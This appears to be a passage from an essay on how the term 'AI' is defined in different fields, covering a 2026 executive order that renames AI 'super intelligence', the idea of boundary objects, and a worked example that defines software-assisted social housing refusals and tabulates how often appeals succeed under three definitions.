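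The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of existing law. Statutes, earlier regulations and existing contracts keep the old term. The firm warns that federal documents may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. The order also calls for a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft it. Congress could use that draft to change which systems the law covers, so it could matter more than the new name.

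A new name can affect research even if the law stays the same. If the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence", some managers who now report using "AI" would probably say no, and the reported share would fall. The FDA would have to add the new term to its keyword search or miss medical devices whose makers had adopted it.

In Chalmers's terms, a disagreement between someone who says "AI" and someone who says "SI" is verbal if both mean the systems in the statute. But he notes that some words, such as "torture" and "terrorism", carry associations that no definition removes. The associations of "super" are much milder, but a driver might find it harder to dispute an alert from a camera called "super-intelligent" than one from software described as misreading one plate in a hundred.

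### Letting each field keep its own

The last proposal accepts that the fields will keep using the term differently. STS scholars would call the term a boundary object. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer developed that idea in a 1989 study of how a zoology museum at Berkeley built its collection in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted payment for the animals they caught. They cooperated for years without agreeing on what the work was for.

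They managed this partly through objects that each group could use in its own way. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. Both had the same outline of the state, so biologists could place a collector's find on their own maps.

The term "AI" lets engineers, lawyers and sociologists attend the same conferences, apply to the same funds and find one another's articles without first agreeing on a definition. Each can still use an exact definition within their own field.

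But the maps worked because they all had the same outline, and "AI" has no agreed boundary. When a lawyer reports that 30 AI systems broke a rule and an engineer reports on the accuracy of 30 AI systems, nobody can tell whether the two lists overlap. The museum also relied on its director's strict instructions to collectors about what to record for each specimen. Star complained in 2010 that people were applying her term to almost anything that groups interpret differently, and neglecting the shared structure that makes cooperation possible.

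Letting each field keep its own definition is therefore the most realistic of the four proposals, but people also need a shared record of the cases when they compare results or decide who is responsible for harm.

### A definition for one project

Suppose a computer scientist, a lawyer, a sociologist and a statistician are studying how 40 councils decide who gets social housing. They have the files on 10,000 refusals and want to know whether appeals succeed more often when software played a part. The computer scientist suggests counting only software that learned from data, and the lawyer would count any output that an official could rely on. The sociologist wants to know what officials did with the output, and the statistician wants a question that clerks in all 40 offices will answer the same way.

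They first write down the purpose, which is to find refusals that deserve a second look. That rules out the computer scientist's suggestion, because a refusal caused by a badly written rule deserves a second look as much as one caused by a badly fitted score.

Next they choose the refusal as the unit to count, rather than the program or council, because one program may affect thousands of people and another only three, and an office may use its software for only some applications. A refusal is "software-assisted" if, before deciding, the official had a software-generated score, ranking, recommendation or summary about that applicant.

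They then decide the awkward cases before they open the files.

- A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income doesn't count. If it also displays "not eligible", it does.
- A credit score that the council bought from another company counts, even though the council doesn't run the software.
- A program that tries many ways of matching families to flats, much as the chess program tries moves, counts if the official saw its ranking.
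- A chatbot that answers general questions on the council's website doesn't count. If an official gave an applicant's letter to a chatbot and read the summary, it does.
- A recommendation that the official claims to have ignored still counts, because nobody can check what influenced the decision. The team records the claim separately.

Two members of the team independently sort the same 50 files, then rewrite any part of the definition they applied differently. For every refusal that counts, they also record the kind of software, which gives the computer scientist the distinction she wanted without letting it determine what the study covers.

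Suppose the files show that 6,000 refusals involved rules written by officials, and that 300 of these were overturned on appeal. Another 1,000 involved a fitted score, and 100 of them were overturned. Chatbot summaries played a part in 500, of which 30 were overturned. The remaining 2,500 involved no software, and 100 of them were overturned. The table shows what the team would have reported under three definitions.

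| What counts | Refusals covered | Overturned on appeal | Overturned among all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any software output about the applicant | 7,500 | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| Only software that learned from data | 1,500 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Only chatbots | 500 | 6.0% | 5.3% |

If the team had called its subject "AI", a newspaper could have reported that AI plays a part in 75, 15 or 5 per cent of refusals, depending on the definition. None of the three rows shows the most useful result, that one in ten refusals involving a fitted score were overturned on appeal. A council could see this only in the four separate groups, so the team publishes those and lets readers combine them. It includes "artificial intelligence" in the article's keywords to help people find it, but leaves the term out of the definition.

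If the team wants to change the definition after seeing the results, it publishes both versions. Recording the kind of software behind each refusal also helps if the councils change their software during the study. When an office replaces its written rules with a fitted score, its refusals move from one group to another, but none enters or leaves the study. Under the computer scientist's definition, the number of AI refusals in that office would have jumped from zero to hundreds in a month, even if the officials had kept refusing the same people.
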